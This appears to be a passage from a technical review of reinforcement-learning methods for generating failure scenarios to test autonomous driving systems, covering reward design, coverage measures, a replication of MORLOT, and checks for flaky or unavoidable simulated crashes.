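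Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained a car to cause trouble among the cars behind it. Those cars used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead, and a rule for changing lanes. The attacking car succeeds only if two of the cars behind it come closer together than a safe distance while it always keeps a safe distance itself, so it can't succeed just by getting hit. The robustness of two combined conditions is the smaller of their scores. For example, if the safe distance is 5 metres and two cars behind come within 1 metre of each other, the first score is +4. If the attacker's own gap falls to 3 metres, the second score is −2, so the combined score is −2 and the attack fails.

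Chang and colleagues, though, gave the attacker one fixed reward if the final robustness score was positive and another if it wasn't, so an attacker that narrowly failed received the same final reward as one that never came close. During the run, the attacker earned reward for moving forward and for speed.

They compared the trained attacker with cross-entropy search, which samples the settings of a ready-made manoeuvre and shifts its sampling towards those that worked best. The counts are averages over four repetitions of 1,000 samples each.

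| Scenario | Successful attacks, trained attacker | Successful attacks, cross-entropy | Seconds per simulation, trained attacker | Seconds per simulation, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars in one lane | 103.75 | 527.75 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Multi-lane highway | 154.75 | 117.75 | 7.2 | 2.2 |

In a single lane, cross-entropy search found five times as many successful attacks as the trained attacker. Chang and colleagues suggest that the search's template suited this narrow scenario. On the multi-lane highway, the trained attacker found 31% more, but each simulation took over three times as long. In 1,000 seconds of simulation, it would find about 21 successful attacks, compared with 54 for cross-entropy search. The advantage of reinforcement learning here is that nobody had to design a template.

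Chang and colleagues also conclude that the trained attacker drove more realistically, because it behaved more like a car that wasn't attacking. On the highway, its average difference from such a car was 0.009 (standard deviation 0.171), compared with 0.087 (standard deviation 0.15) for cross-entropy search. With that much spread and only four repetitions, these results are weak evidence of a difference between the two methods.

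### Earning reward without a useful failure

A generator rewarded for collisions may learn to ram the tested car, cut in one metre ahead of it, or place an obstacle where no driver could stop in time. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynasto* that many testing methods value all collisions equally, which makes it hard to tell a fault in the tested car from a collision that the other driver forced.

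Simple realism rules may not exclude forced collisions. In DeepQTest, a new pedestrian or car must appear at least 8 metres from the tested car. But a car moving at 12 metres per second needs 9 metres to stop, even if it immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A pedestrian can therefore satisfy the rule and still be too close for the car to avoid by braking.

The probability term in adaptive stress testing lowers the reward for ramming if ramming is rare in the model of driver behavior. Ramming may still be the most probable failure if the tested car avoids everything else.

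A generator can also earn reward without causing any failure. If it earns reward for being near the tested car at every step, it may follow the car closely for the whole run. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by counting the miss distance only once, at the end. Another solution is to reward changes in nearness, so that moving closer earns reward and backing away loses it. A generator that repeatedly approaches and retreats then gains nothing overall. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a predictor of crash risk, and cites a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that adding a reward of this form doesn't change which policy is best.

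### Giving the bonus only for valid collisions

In Dynasto, the generator controls one car on a two-lane highway and receives the full bonus only for a valid collision. A collision is valid only if the generator's car left the tested car enough room when it began its manoeuvre. A program checks each collision against rules based on scenarios from ISO 34502. A collision is invalid if the generator's car cut in too close, braked too close in front, or accelerated into the back of the tested car.

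When the tested car is behind in the same lane, the safe distance in metres is

(v_f² − v_l²) / 10 + 0.2 v_f + 5

where v_f is the speed of the following car and v_l the speed of the leading car, both in metres per second. The first term assumes that both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the second allows the tested car 0.2 seconds to react. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres, which the follower covers in 0.4 seconds. A reaction time of one second would raise it to 30 metres. A collision after a cut-in 12 metres ahead is therefore valid under Dynasto's rules but would be invalid with the longer reaction time, so testers need to justify that number.

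At each step inside the safe distance, the generator receives a reward between 0 and 1 that grows as the cars get closer. A valid collision adds 30 points. An invalid one subtracts a fifth of the difference, in metres, between the safe distance and the distance at which the car cut in, so cutting in at 4 metres when the safe distance is 10 subtracts 1.2 points. The bonus has to be large because a run can last 40 steps, and staying at half the safe distance throughout would earn 20 points without a collision.

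Humeniuk and colleagues tested this validity reward on the two driving policies from the study by Doreste and colleagues, whose generator earned reward for every collision. Each method could use up to 4,000 test runs. The generator with the validity reward found the most valid failures, followed by a genetic algorithm that fixed the other car's actions in advance, and then the generator of Doreste and colleagues. The first-place result is to be expected, since the same rules defined the reward and decided which failures counted. The recordings are better evidence that the failures were useful. In the examples they watched, Humeniuk and colleagues saw the tested car change lanes into the car beside it, fail to brake for a slowing car, and merge with too little room.

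Dynasto's second step takes the failures the generator found and searches for new starting positions, lanes and speeds. The other car repeats its recorded actions while the tested car reacts to the new situation. With the same total budget, adding this step found up to 70% more valid failures than using the validity reward alone.

The paper's conclusion reports over 22% more failure patterns (groups of failures with a similar sequence of events) than the baselines found. In the detailed results, about 22% is the gain from searching over starting conditions while the generator trains, compared with using the validity reward alone. The two-step version found about 50% more patterns than the reinforcement-learning baseline. These gains come mainly from varying the starting conditions rather than from the validity reward. All the tests used a two-dimensional simulator with two vehicles, and Humeniuk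 and colleagues left merging and exit lanes for later work.

### Looking for crashes that the car could have avoided

Dynasto checks how the other driver behaved, whereas ScenePilot checks whether the tested car could still have avoided the crash. These checks can give different results, for example when a driver runs a red light but the tested car has a clear view and enough room to stop. Neither method includes a probability term, so a valid or avoidable crash may still be very rare on the road.

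At each step, ScenePilot calculates the predicted risk that the tested car will crash and a physical score based on the distance needed to stop with maximum braking and no reaction delay. For two cars driving towards each other, this distance is the sum of their stopping distances, which is 30 metres if each is travelling at 15 metres per second and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. If the gap is shorter than this, the physical score also includes how far the cars could move sideways in the time left. A negative physical score means that neither braking nor steering could prevent the collision.

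The generator tries to raise the predicted risk while keeping the physical score above a threshold. If the score is below the threshold now or will be at the next step, training pushes only towards making the crash avoidable again. Otherwise, it pushes towards more risk. Averaging the score over the run would work less well, because a few steps where the crash is unavoidable could have little effect on the average. For example, 95 steps with a score of 1 and five with a score of −1 average 0.9. The threshold also changes during training, so that the scenarios vary in how close they come to the physical limit.

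Ruan and colleagues tested ScenePilot in eight traffic situations against three driving policies. On average, 89.3% of its runs ended in a collision, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the best of the other methods. ScenePilot also had fewer moments with a negative physical score before the collision. As with Dynasto, this comparison used the same score that guided training, so it doesn't test whether the score is right.

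They also tried each half of the method alone. In the red-light situation, the collision rate was 37% with only the risk limit, 75% with only the physical limit, and 93% with both. For right turns, the rates were 12%, 74% and 91%. The variant with only the risk limit had to keep the predicted risk below its maximum, so it tended to stay within what the tested car could handle. Its low collision rate is therefore weak evidence of how useful the risk predictor is in the full method.

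ScenePilot's scenarios were also useful for training. Ruan and colleagues retrained one driving policy on them and tested it on new routes, where its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. Retraining on ChatScene's scenarios reduced it to 13.4%. ScenePilot gave better results than ChatScene for lane changes (12.5% against 55%) but worse ones for an obstacle on a straight road (20% against 5%).

The high collision rates partly reflect how little the three driving policies can observe. Each receives only four values: the distance to the next point on its route, its forward speed, its turning speed, and whether there is a vehicle in front. It has no direct information about a car approaching from the side, so it may fail to avoid a crash that a driver with a full view could avoid. Ruan and colleagues also generated 100 left-turn scenarios using the autopilot of the driving simulator CARLA and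 replayed them on seven driving systems. The collision rate was 11% for the autopilot and 16% for TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, but 88% for one of the three simple policies. Although the method aims at avoidable crashes, the collision rate depends heavily on which system is driving. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their main selection of scenarios relied on a surrogate and may favour that surrogate's weaknesses.

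## Rewarding coverage, and checking the result against random search

If every failure earns the same reward, a generator that can already produce one failure mode earns nothing extra for finding another. Suppose a car has three failure modes, A, B and C, and the generator can attempt one per run. Attempting A makes the car fail 90% of the time, B 50%, and C 10%. With one point per failure, the expected rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the best policy always attempts A. In 1,000 runs it produces about 900 failures, all from mode A.

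A program that picked one of the three at random would produce only about 500 failures in 1,000 runs, but they would cover all three modes, including about 33 failures from C. The trained generator finds more failures, but from fewer modes. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help, because it would only settle on A sooner.

### Paying less for repeats

A novelty reward shrinks each time the generator finds another failure in the same mode. Suppose the nth failure found in a mode is worth 1/√n points. Trying for a fourth A then has an expected reward of 0.9/√4 = 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 for a first B, so after three As the generator does better to try B. By the hundredth A, the expected reward has fallen to 0.09, below the 0.10 for a first C. A generator that always picked the option with the highest expected reward would first try C after about 140 runs, having found about 80 As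 and 25 Bs.

The generator divides its runs according to how quickly the reward falls. If the nth failure is worth 1/√n, the generator eventually attempts A, B and C in the ratio 9 to 5 to 1, so only one run in 15 goes to C, the rarest mode. If the nth failure is worth 1/n, the generator first tries C after about 20 runs and eventually gives each mode the same number of runs.

Real training is harder than this because the generator has to estimate the three success rates from its own attempts. Ten attempts at C have a 35% chance of producing no failure, which would make C look worthless. The reward for an identical crash also falls during training, so what the generator learned early on about A goes out of date. Testers should save every failure found during training, because the finished policy may produce only the failure mode that earned the highest reward at the end.

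A program also has to identify each failure's mode during training. Testers who have no list of modes can reward the distance between a new failure and the most similar earlier one, and some testers of language models use diversity rewards of this kind. This gives the generator another way to earn reward without finding anything useful. If the distance includes the position of the sun, the generator can repeat one crash at 9, 10 and 11 in the morning and earn a novelty reward each time.

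### What a coverage measure counts

Programmers often measure how much of the code their tests execute. This measure is not very informative about a learned driving system, because a neural network executes almost the same code on every input. Testers of such systems instead count the requirements, situations, physical surroundings or kinds of failure their tests cover. Each of these counts can rise without the tester learning anything new about the system. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a review of the field, lists the lack of standard terms among its main findings.

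Requirement coverage is the share of requirements that the tested system has violated at least once. It is easy to calculate and explain, but one event can count more than once. For example, a car that drifts out of its lane and hits another car violates two requirements. The measure also ignores repeat violations of the same requirement, so a car that hits pedestrians for three different reasons gets the same score as a car that hits them for only one.

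Situation coverage measures how many of the possible test circumstances have been tried. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) defines a situation as the initial configuration before the simulation starts. Its test generator counts how often it has produced each situation, then chooses the next batch to fill gaps and even out the counts. With five kinds of weather, four junction layouts and six positions for another car, there are 120 situations. Because the measure doesn't include what happens after the start, one run of each situation would give full coverage even if all 120 runs were uneventful.

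The coverage measure in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) uses the highest and lowest values in the test suite itself as its limits. If the fastest car in the suite travels at 15 metres per second, the suite can score well without any motorway driving. The paper acknowledges this and suggests basing absolute limits on the conditions in which the car is supposed to operate.

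Dividing a continuous quantity such as speed into bands is arbitrary, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Tu et al. (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid bands by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results for untested settings and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Their method, GUARD, uses the model to divide the space of scenarios at a chosen probability threshold. Such models usually assume that similar settings give similar results, so they can mark a region as safe even though it contains a narrow failure, such as the precisely timed weave in the earlier example.

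*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) measures coverage of the car's surroundings from its sensor readings. It discards whatever lies outside the region the car could physically reach, given its speed and dynamics, and approximates what remains with a simple geometric shape. A run adds to coverage when it produces a shape that earlier runs did not, since different shapes are likely to lead to different behaviour. In the paper's study of two vehicles in two simulators, coverage had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes found.

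That correlation is encouraging, but larger test suites tend to produce both more shapes and more crashes, so it doesn't by itself mean that new shapes lead to new failures. Moving a parked van by half a metre can create a new shape without changing how the car drives. The outline of a bin can also resemble that of a child. Another limitation of PhysCov, GUARD and similar measures, according to *SCOUT* (2025), is that they often depend on the abstractions of a particular simulator or on an explicit model of the environment. *SCOUT* instead uses a large vision-language model to label scenes for coverage, and trains a small model to predict those labels from sensor features. Any mistakes in the labels then carry over into the coverage figure.

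Counting groups of similar failures, as Dynasto does with its failure patterns, comes closest to counting failure modes. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) evaluated competing tools on how effectively they exposed failures and how diverse those failures were. The number of groups depends on how different two failures must be to count separately. If weather counts as a difference, the same rear-end collision in sun, fog and rain makes three groups.

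When the reward is a coverage measure, the generator will learn the easiest way to raise it. Testers should therefore also judge the results with a measure that was not used in training.

### MORLOT: one table for each requirement

In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2023) present MORLOT, which is designed to make the tested system violate as many different requirements as possible. They tested it on TransFuser, then the highest-ranked publicly available system on the CARLA simulator's leaderboard. They used a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. In each, another car starts 10 metres ahead of the tested car, and a pedestrian stands on a footpath 20 metres away.

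The tested car must meet six requirements. It must stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects such as traffic signs, reach its destination in time, and obey traffic lights. At each step, the generator makes one of 17 small changes, such as changing the front car's throttle by 0.1 or its steering by 0.01, or thickening the fog slightly.

MORLOT learns by Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, the program updates the entry:

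Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The study set the learning rate α to 0.01 and the discount γ to 0.9. MORLOT has six of these tables, one for each requirement, and works as follows:

1. It marks all six requirements as uncovered and resets the simulator.
2. At each step, it finds the uncovered requirement that had the highest reward at the previous step, meaning the one closest to a violation. It takes the best action from that requirement's table. If the front car is 10 metres from the tested car and the pedestrian is 20 metres away, it uses the table for vehicle collisions.
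3. Some of the time it picks a random action instead. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first 48 minutes of a four-hour run, then stays there.
4. It applies the action, receives six rewards and updates all six tables. For most requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the remaining distance to a violation, or 1,000,000 if the violation happens.
5. When the car violates a requirement, MORLOT saves the sequence of actions and removes that requirement from the uncovered list. It continues with the others until the time runs out.

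MORLOT removes a requirement after one violation. This is an extreme form of novelty reward, because a second violation of the same requirement no longer affects which table MORLOT uses.

Ul Haq and colleagues ran MORLOT, random search and two evolutionary methods ten times on each of the three routes, for four hours each time. They concluded that MORLOT was significantly more effective and efficient than the other three methods, with a large effect size. The chance that a MORLOT run violated more requirements than a random search run, counting ties as half, was between 0.91 and 0.99, depending on the route. The table shows their results added up across the routes.

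| Requirement | Random runs with a violation, out of 30 | MORLOT runs with a violation, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 9 | 15 |
| Avoid other vehicles | 0 | 22 |
| Avoid pedestrians | 16 | 27 |
| Avoid fixed objects | 0 | 0 |
| Reach destination in time | 17 | 12 |
| Obey traffic lights | 0 | 8 |

The largest difference is in vehicle collisions. Random search and the two evolutionary methods caused none in a combined 360 hours of testing. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the front car well enough to make the tested car hit it.

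### The replication

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a different explanation. They reran the published code on the same three routes with the same four-hour limit, but with 20 repetitions instead of 10. While reading the code, they found a setting called "RL" that changed how the program detected violations. The instructions did not mention this setting until Ul Haq and colleagues added it later.

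When the setting was on, as it was by default, the program read and then deleted the simulator's record of sensor-detected violations at every step. MORLOT could use these readings, but random search checked the record only at the end of an episode, after the program had deleted it, so it had to rely on calculated distances. The program measured distance from the centres of the boxes representing the two objects. Depending on the angle, this distance could stay slightly above zero even when the boxes overlapped. When that happened in a random run, the program didn't count the collision.

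Giamattei and colleagues ran random search with the setting on and off. The table gives the average number of violations in four hours.

| Route | MORLOT | Random search, setting corrected | Random search, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the default setting, they reproduced the original result. With the corrected setting, MORLOT and random search achieved almost equal requirement coverage, with no statistically significant difference on any route. Both methods found violations of two to four of the six requirements in every run.

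The two kinds of violation that only MORLOT had found also appeared in the corrected random runs. On the left turn, random search caused an average of 9.20 collisions with the front car, compared with 9.60 for MORLOT. On the right turn, it made the tested car break traffic rules 1.20 times per run, compared with 1.25 for MORLOT. With the default setting, both counts for random search were zero. The replication didn't include the evolutionary methods, so it's unknown whether the same problem affected them, though their lack of vehicle collisions is suspicious.

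### Why MORLOT learned so little

Fair counting removes MORLOT's advantage, but doesn't explain why hours of learning made so little difference. Giamattei and colleagues identified two causes.

The first is that the generator hardly ever encountered the same state twice. A state consists of 19 values, including the positions and speeds of both cars, the pedestrian's movements, the rain, the fog and the height of the sun. Ul Haq and colleagues describe rounding these values, but the replication showed that the code joined the continuous values into one long string, so a tiny difference in any of them created a new row in the table. The tables grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, which means most rows were visited only once.

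Q-learning can't work under these conditions. When a collision earns 1,000,000 points, the entry for the final action before it rises from zero to 10,000. The entry for the previous step rises only if the generator returns to that earlier state, and then by about 90 points. If the generator never returns there, it never learns which earlier actions led to the collision. Rounding would help, but the rounding described in the 2023 paper still leaves over 100,000 combinations of weather, fog and light settings alone.

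The second cause is the rule for choosing a table. Once MORLOT had violated the easy requirements, it often switched to the table for the fixed-object requirement. That requirement had the third-highest average reward because the tested car often passed near signs and traffic lights. The car never hit one in either study, so MORLOT spent the rest of its time on a violation that was probably close to impossible.

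Any method that removes requirements from its list after a violation can run into this problem, since the hardest requirements stay on the list longest. One solution would be to limit the time spent on each requirement and move on if the best result stops improving. Nearness to a violation is also a poor guide for some requirements. The reward for making the car miss its destination starts at its maximum and falls as the car drives along the route, almost regardless of what the generator does. For traffic lights, the generator gets no reward until a violation happens.

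### A deep Q-network on the same routes

Giamattei and colleagues then tried a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network that can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. They simplified the task to a single requirement, avoiding the front car, and again ran each method 20 times for four hours on each route.

On the straight road and the right turn, the network caused about twice as many collisions as random search, a significant difference. On the straight road, it also caused its first collision an hour earlier on average. Ordinary Q-learning still did no better than random search, even though with a single requirement it didn't have to choose between tables. Its result therefore supports the first explanation for MORLOT's failure.

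On the left turn, the network caused significantly fewer collisions than random search. It learned to steer the front car back towards the tested car, which reduced the distance between them during training but rarely led to a collision. Most collisions on this route happened when the front car drove straight into an obstacle at the start of the curve and stopped with its tail in the tested car's lane.

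Random search mostly drove the vehicle straight. Only two of the 17 actions affect steering, so 100 random steps include about 12 steering changes of 0.01 each. Many of these cancel out, leaving a typical net change of about 0.03, where 1 is full lock. Random search averaged 11 collisions on the left turn, compared with about one on the straight road and fewer than one on the right turn.

The reward explains why the network learned to favor closeness over collisions. Each step earned up to about 100 points for closeness, while a collision earned 1,000,000. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, earning 100 points at every step is worth 1,000 in total, the same as a collision about 66 steps in the future. A later collision is worth less than staying as close as possible. The generator acted at every simulator step, and a run could last up to 2,500 steps, so many collisions may have been too distant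 to outweigh the reward for closeness. Giamattei and colleagues attribute the poor result to the conflict between the two parts of the reward, which discounting would make worse.

The successful routes also provide some evidence that the network collapsed onto one failure mode. On both, it learned to drive the front car into obstacles on the right along very similar paths, leaving the car's tail in the lane for the tested car to hit. However, random search often caused this type of crash too, and the researchers compared the paths by eye without counting modes. The network found more collisions than random search, but there is little evidence that it found more kinds.

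They repeated the experiment with two other requirements, staying in lane and avoiding pedestrians. The table compares the number of violations for the network and for random search.

| Requirement | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the front car | Network better | Network worse | Network better |
| Stay in lane | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
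| Avoid pedestrians | Network worse | No significant difference | Network worse |

The network did significantly better than random search in two of the nine comparisons and significantly worse in three. Giamattei and colleagues argue that it does best where random search rarely finds violations. This is plausible and fits the two comparisons where the network did significantly better, but the evidence from the other hard cases is weak. In the lane test on the straight road, for example, the network found a violation in three of its 20 runs and random search in one.

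### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared ways of rewarding scenarios that violate several requirements at once. They tested Interfuser, an end-to-end driving system, on six roads in CARLA. The requirements covered distance, time to collision, finishing the route, smooth acceleration and a reasonable speed.

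One generator was a deep Q-network whose reward was the average across all the requirements. The other used envelope Q-learning, which draws a new set of weights at the start of each training episode and gives them to the network along with the state. Suppose one scenario scores 1 for distance and 0 for comfort, while another scores 0.4 for both. With equal weights, the first scenario gets the higher reward, 0.5 against 0.4. With a weight of 0.8 for comfort and 0.2 for distance, the second gets the higher reward, 0.4 against 0.2. Changing the weights between episodes therefore encourages variety without requiring a list of failure modes.

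The two generators were about equally effective in many cases. The generator with varying weights tended to find more violations and consistently covered a broader range of scenarios, while the one with equal weights found more severe violations. The number of violations depends partly on the thresholds. With the paper's example threshold of 5 metres for a safe distance, a car passing normally in the next lane could count as a violation.

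Wu and colleagues also report that both generators significantly outperformed random search in a pilot study. This supports using a trained generator to find violations, but the pilot compared effectiveness, and random search often does well on variety. The main experiments left out random search, so they can't show whether the generator with varying weights covers a broader range than random search would.

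A preliminary result from August 2026 shows a much larger gap. In *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026), a deep Q-network reached at least one state worth reviewing in 99.83% of evaluation episodes, compared with 5.17% for random sampling, averaged over five random seeds. The rule for which states were worth reviewing was separate from the reward, which makes the comparison more convincing. But a generator could achieve the same percentage by reaching the same state in every episode, so the result is no evidence of variety. The paper describes the experiment as a reduced pilot in simulation.

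### Checks for a fair comparison

Testers can avoid the problem in the MORLOT study by recording every run in the same format and then applying one detection program to all the recordings. They can also take a crash found by the trained generator, replay it as if random search had produced it, and confirm that it is still counted as a crash. If one method finds no failures of a common type, as happened with random search and vehicle collisions, testers should check the detection rules before crediting the other method.

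Both methods should have the same total budget, including training. The four-hour limit in the replication included the time the network spent learning, whereas the two-hour comparison of RIGAA, the road-building tool described earlier, left out training on the surrogate. Suppose training takes T runs, after which the generator causes failures at a rate q, while random search causes them at a rate p. Ignoring any failures during training, the generator is ahead only after

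N > qT / (q − p)

runs in total. With 5,000 training runs and rates of 60% and 10%, it overtakes random search after 6,000 runs. If random search already succeeds 50% of the time, it takes 30,000. Training is therefore easier to justify when failures are rare.

Random search also needs a fair choice of actions. In the MORLOT tests, small random changes to the steering mostly cancelled out, so random search rarely made the front car turn. It might have done much better by choosing random manoeuvres, such as a lane change that lasts several seconds. If a trained generator uses manoeuvres, the random baseline should use them too, because otherwise the comparison can't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of better actions. The baseline is for measuring whether learning helps, and its failure rate doesn't estimate how often the car would fail on the road.

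Each method needs several complete repetitions, with training started afresh each time. Even if one trained generator produces a thousand crashes, another training run might have settled on a different failure mode. Even 20 repetitions may be too few. In the pedestrian test on the left turn, the network seemed to do better than random search, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Giamattei and colleagues calculated that a reliable comparison would take about 140 repetitions and weeks of computation.

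Testers should also report how many distinct failure modes each method found, using grouping rules that they fixed before seeing the results. A graph of modes found against runs completed is more useful than the final number, because it shows whether a method is still finding new ones. For random search, the Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next failure will belong to a new mode. It is the number of modes seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures, so if 200 failures include six modes that appeared only once, the chance is about 3%. This works only if the method keeps drawing scenarios from the same distribution, which a generator that is still learning doesn't do. A generator that has collapsed onto mode A would give an estimate of zero, however many other modes the car has.

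## Sorting real failures from errors of the simulator or the scenario

A count of failure modes means little if some of the failures come from the simulator. The generator observes the tested system only through the simulator, so a programming error that produces a collision earns the same reward as a real driving fault. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) describes a CARLA scenario in which a bug let the car drive straight through a street barrier. The car passed through the barrier in all ten runs, but the simulator reported between zero and five collisions per run. The study didn't use a trained generator, but one rewarded for collisions could learn to guide the car to the barrier, because the bug is always there, while a real weakness might take thousands of episodes to find. A probability term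 wouldn't prevent this if driving along that road is ordinary.

Testers therefore need to check failing runs before counting them. A sensible order is:

1. Run the scenario again and see whether the failure repeats.
2. Calculate whether a competent driver could have avoided it.
3. Judge whether it could happen on a road.
4. Run it in a more accurate simulator.
5. Work out which failure mode it belongs to.

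The quickest checks come first. Rerunning a failure needs only the existing simulator, and checking whether it was avoidable often takes a few lines of arithmetic, whereas an accurate simulator may need several minutes per run. If thousands of failing runs remain after these checks, a team can group them roughly by appearance and rerun only a few from each group in the accurate simulator.

### Does the failure repeat?

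A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing in it has changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured how common this is in five test setups. The study ran 1,000 random tests ten times each in every setup (100 tests for TransFuser, which is slow to run). The first four setups had four requirements each, so for these the table gives the lowest and highest share of flaky tests across the requirements.

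| Simulator | Driving system | Tests with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in driver | 4–16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, a modular system | 0–6% |
| CARLA | TransFuser, an end-to-end system | 0–40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver | 22–74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver, lane keeping only | 1% |

The last two rows have the same simulator and driver, so the design of the tests matters too. The lane-keeping tests use a single-lane road with no other vehicles, so there is less to vary.

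Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 scenarios from a standard CARLA benchmark ten times each with TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser. In 40 of them (31%), the number of violations changed between runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the table, because it includes scenarios where the car failed every time but committed a different number of violations, such as running one red light or two. In one scenario, the car met another car at a four-way junction and sometimes got through safely, sometimes hit the other car, and sometimes ended up with each blocking the other. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave consistent results in all 200 of its scenarios, but it was tested with a different driving system, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two simulators. A simulator can also give the same unrealistic result every time.

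One likely cause is that parallel programs can finish in a different order. Another is that adding the same decimal numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that differences like these shift a car very slightly, enough to change what happens at a junction.

Flakiness is more misleading in a search, because a search keeps the scenarios that failed. Suppose 1,000 scenarios each have a 10% chance of failing on any run. One run of each produces about 100 failures, but if the testers rerun those 100 once, only about 10 fail again.

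Amini and colleagues compared two versions of random search. One ran each test once, and the other ran each test ten times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. With Pylot, the number of tests in which the car hit or almost touched another vehicle rose from 19 to 66. For CARLA's built-in driver, they report a rise from zero to 645 out of about 1,000 tests. Flakiness alone can hardly explain the second increase, since only 66 of the 1,000 tests in their first experiment passed this requirement in some runs and failed it in others.

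Some testers discard tests whose results change between runs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) left out the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky in this way. This can discard real failures. When Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests, only one showed something physically impossible: the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly turning round on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary differences, such as a collision that happened in only some runs.

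If a car hits someone in three runs out of ten because of a difference of a few centimetres, it is close to the limit of what it can handle, and real traffic varies by more than that. It is therefore better to record the share of runs that fail than to delete the test. The variation can also come from the tested system. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a lift system that runs in a deterministic simulator but assigns lifts with a randomised search. If such a system fails occasionally, the fault may well be in the system rather than the simulator.

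Ten reruns can still miss a failure that occurs in only 10% of runs. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking the simulator before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each. At five minutes per run, this takes about 25 hours.

### Could a competent driver have avoided it?

The simplest way to judge avoidability is to compare the distance available with the distance the car needs to stop. For a car at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

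v × t + v² / 2a

If the car travels at 11.2 metres per second (25 miles per hour), reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs

11.2 × 0.5 + 11.2² / (2 × 7) = 5.6 + 9.0 ≈ 14.6 metres

If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead and stays in the car's path, braking can't prevent the collision. The car travels 5.6 metres before it starts to brake and has only 4.4 metres left, so it hits her at about 8 metres per second. Braking still halves the energy of the impact, so if the tested car didn't brake at all, it has a fault that engineers should fix.

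Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on the assumed reaction time and braking. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which is closer to a human driver's, the stopping distance is 25.8 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds on a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, it is 21.3 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car can therefore stop in time under the original assumptions but not under either of these. Testers should set these values before they look at the failures, because almost any crash can be classed as unavoidable if the assumed braking is weak enough.

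They also need to decide when the calculation starts. If the pedestrian had been waiting at the kerb in plain view, a careful driver might already have slowed down, and from 8.8 metres per second the car could have stopped within 10 metres. The crosswalk car described earlier ignores pedestrians until they enter the road, so starting the calculation when she steps out would hide that fault. Steering also matters, since a car that can't stop in time may still be able to swerve.

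Dynasto and ScenePilot build limits of this kind into the reward. CCTest, one of the methods reviewed by Song and colleagues, instead uses braking distance and acceleration to calculate the hardest positions and speeds that a car can still manage, and tests the driving system there. In the example above, that would mean a pedestrian stepping out just under 15 metres ahead. Practitioners considered such tests highly valuable because differences between systems are clearest near the limit.

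### Could it happen on a road?

Even if a driver could avoid a simulated collision, it may be one that no real road user would cause. A probability model can rule out some of these cases, but people still need to review the scenarios.

Song and colleagues presented 17 testing methods to 21 practitioners at one car maker. The practitioners found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret, and thought that searching only for requirement violations could produce unrealistic scenarios. They had similar doubts about Wu and colleagues' method, which rewards violations of several requirements at once.

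They didn't object to reinforcement learning in general. They found MARL-OT, which coordinates several vehicles and then applies realistic manoeuvres such as braking and lane changes, highly relevant to their work. They also thought a pedestrian trained to cause collisions could add useful scenarios to their collection. They generally preferred methods that used real traffic data or limited what the generator could do.

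Strange scenarios sometimes point to ordinary problems. One method puts a specially designed pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt to make the car drive unsafely. The practitioners found this highly relevant because they had seen cars fail to detect pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background. They were more sceptical of a method that changes individual pixels, since it's unclear whether a real camera would record such an image.

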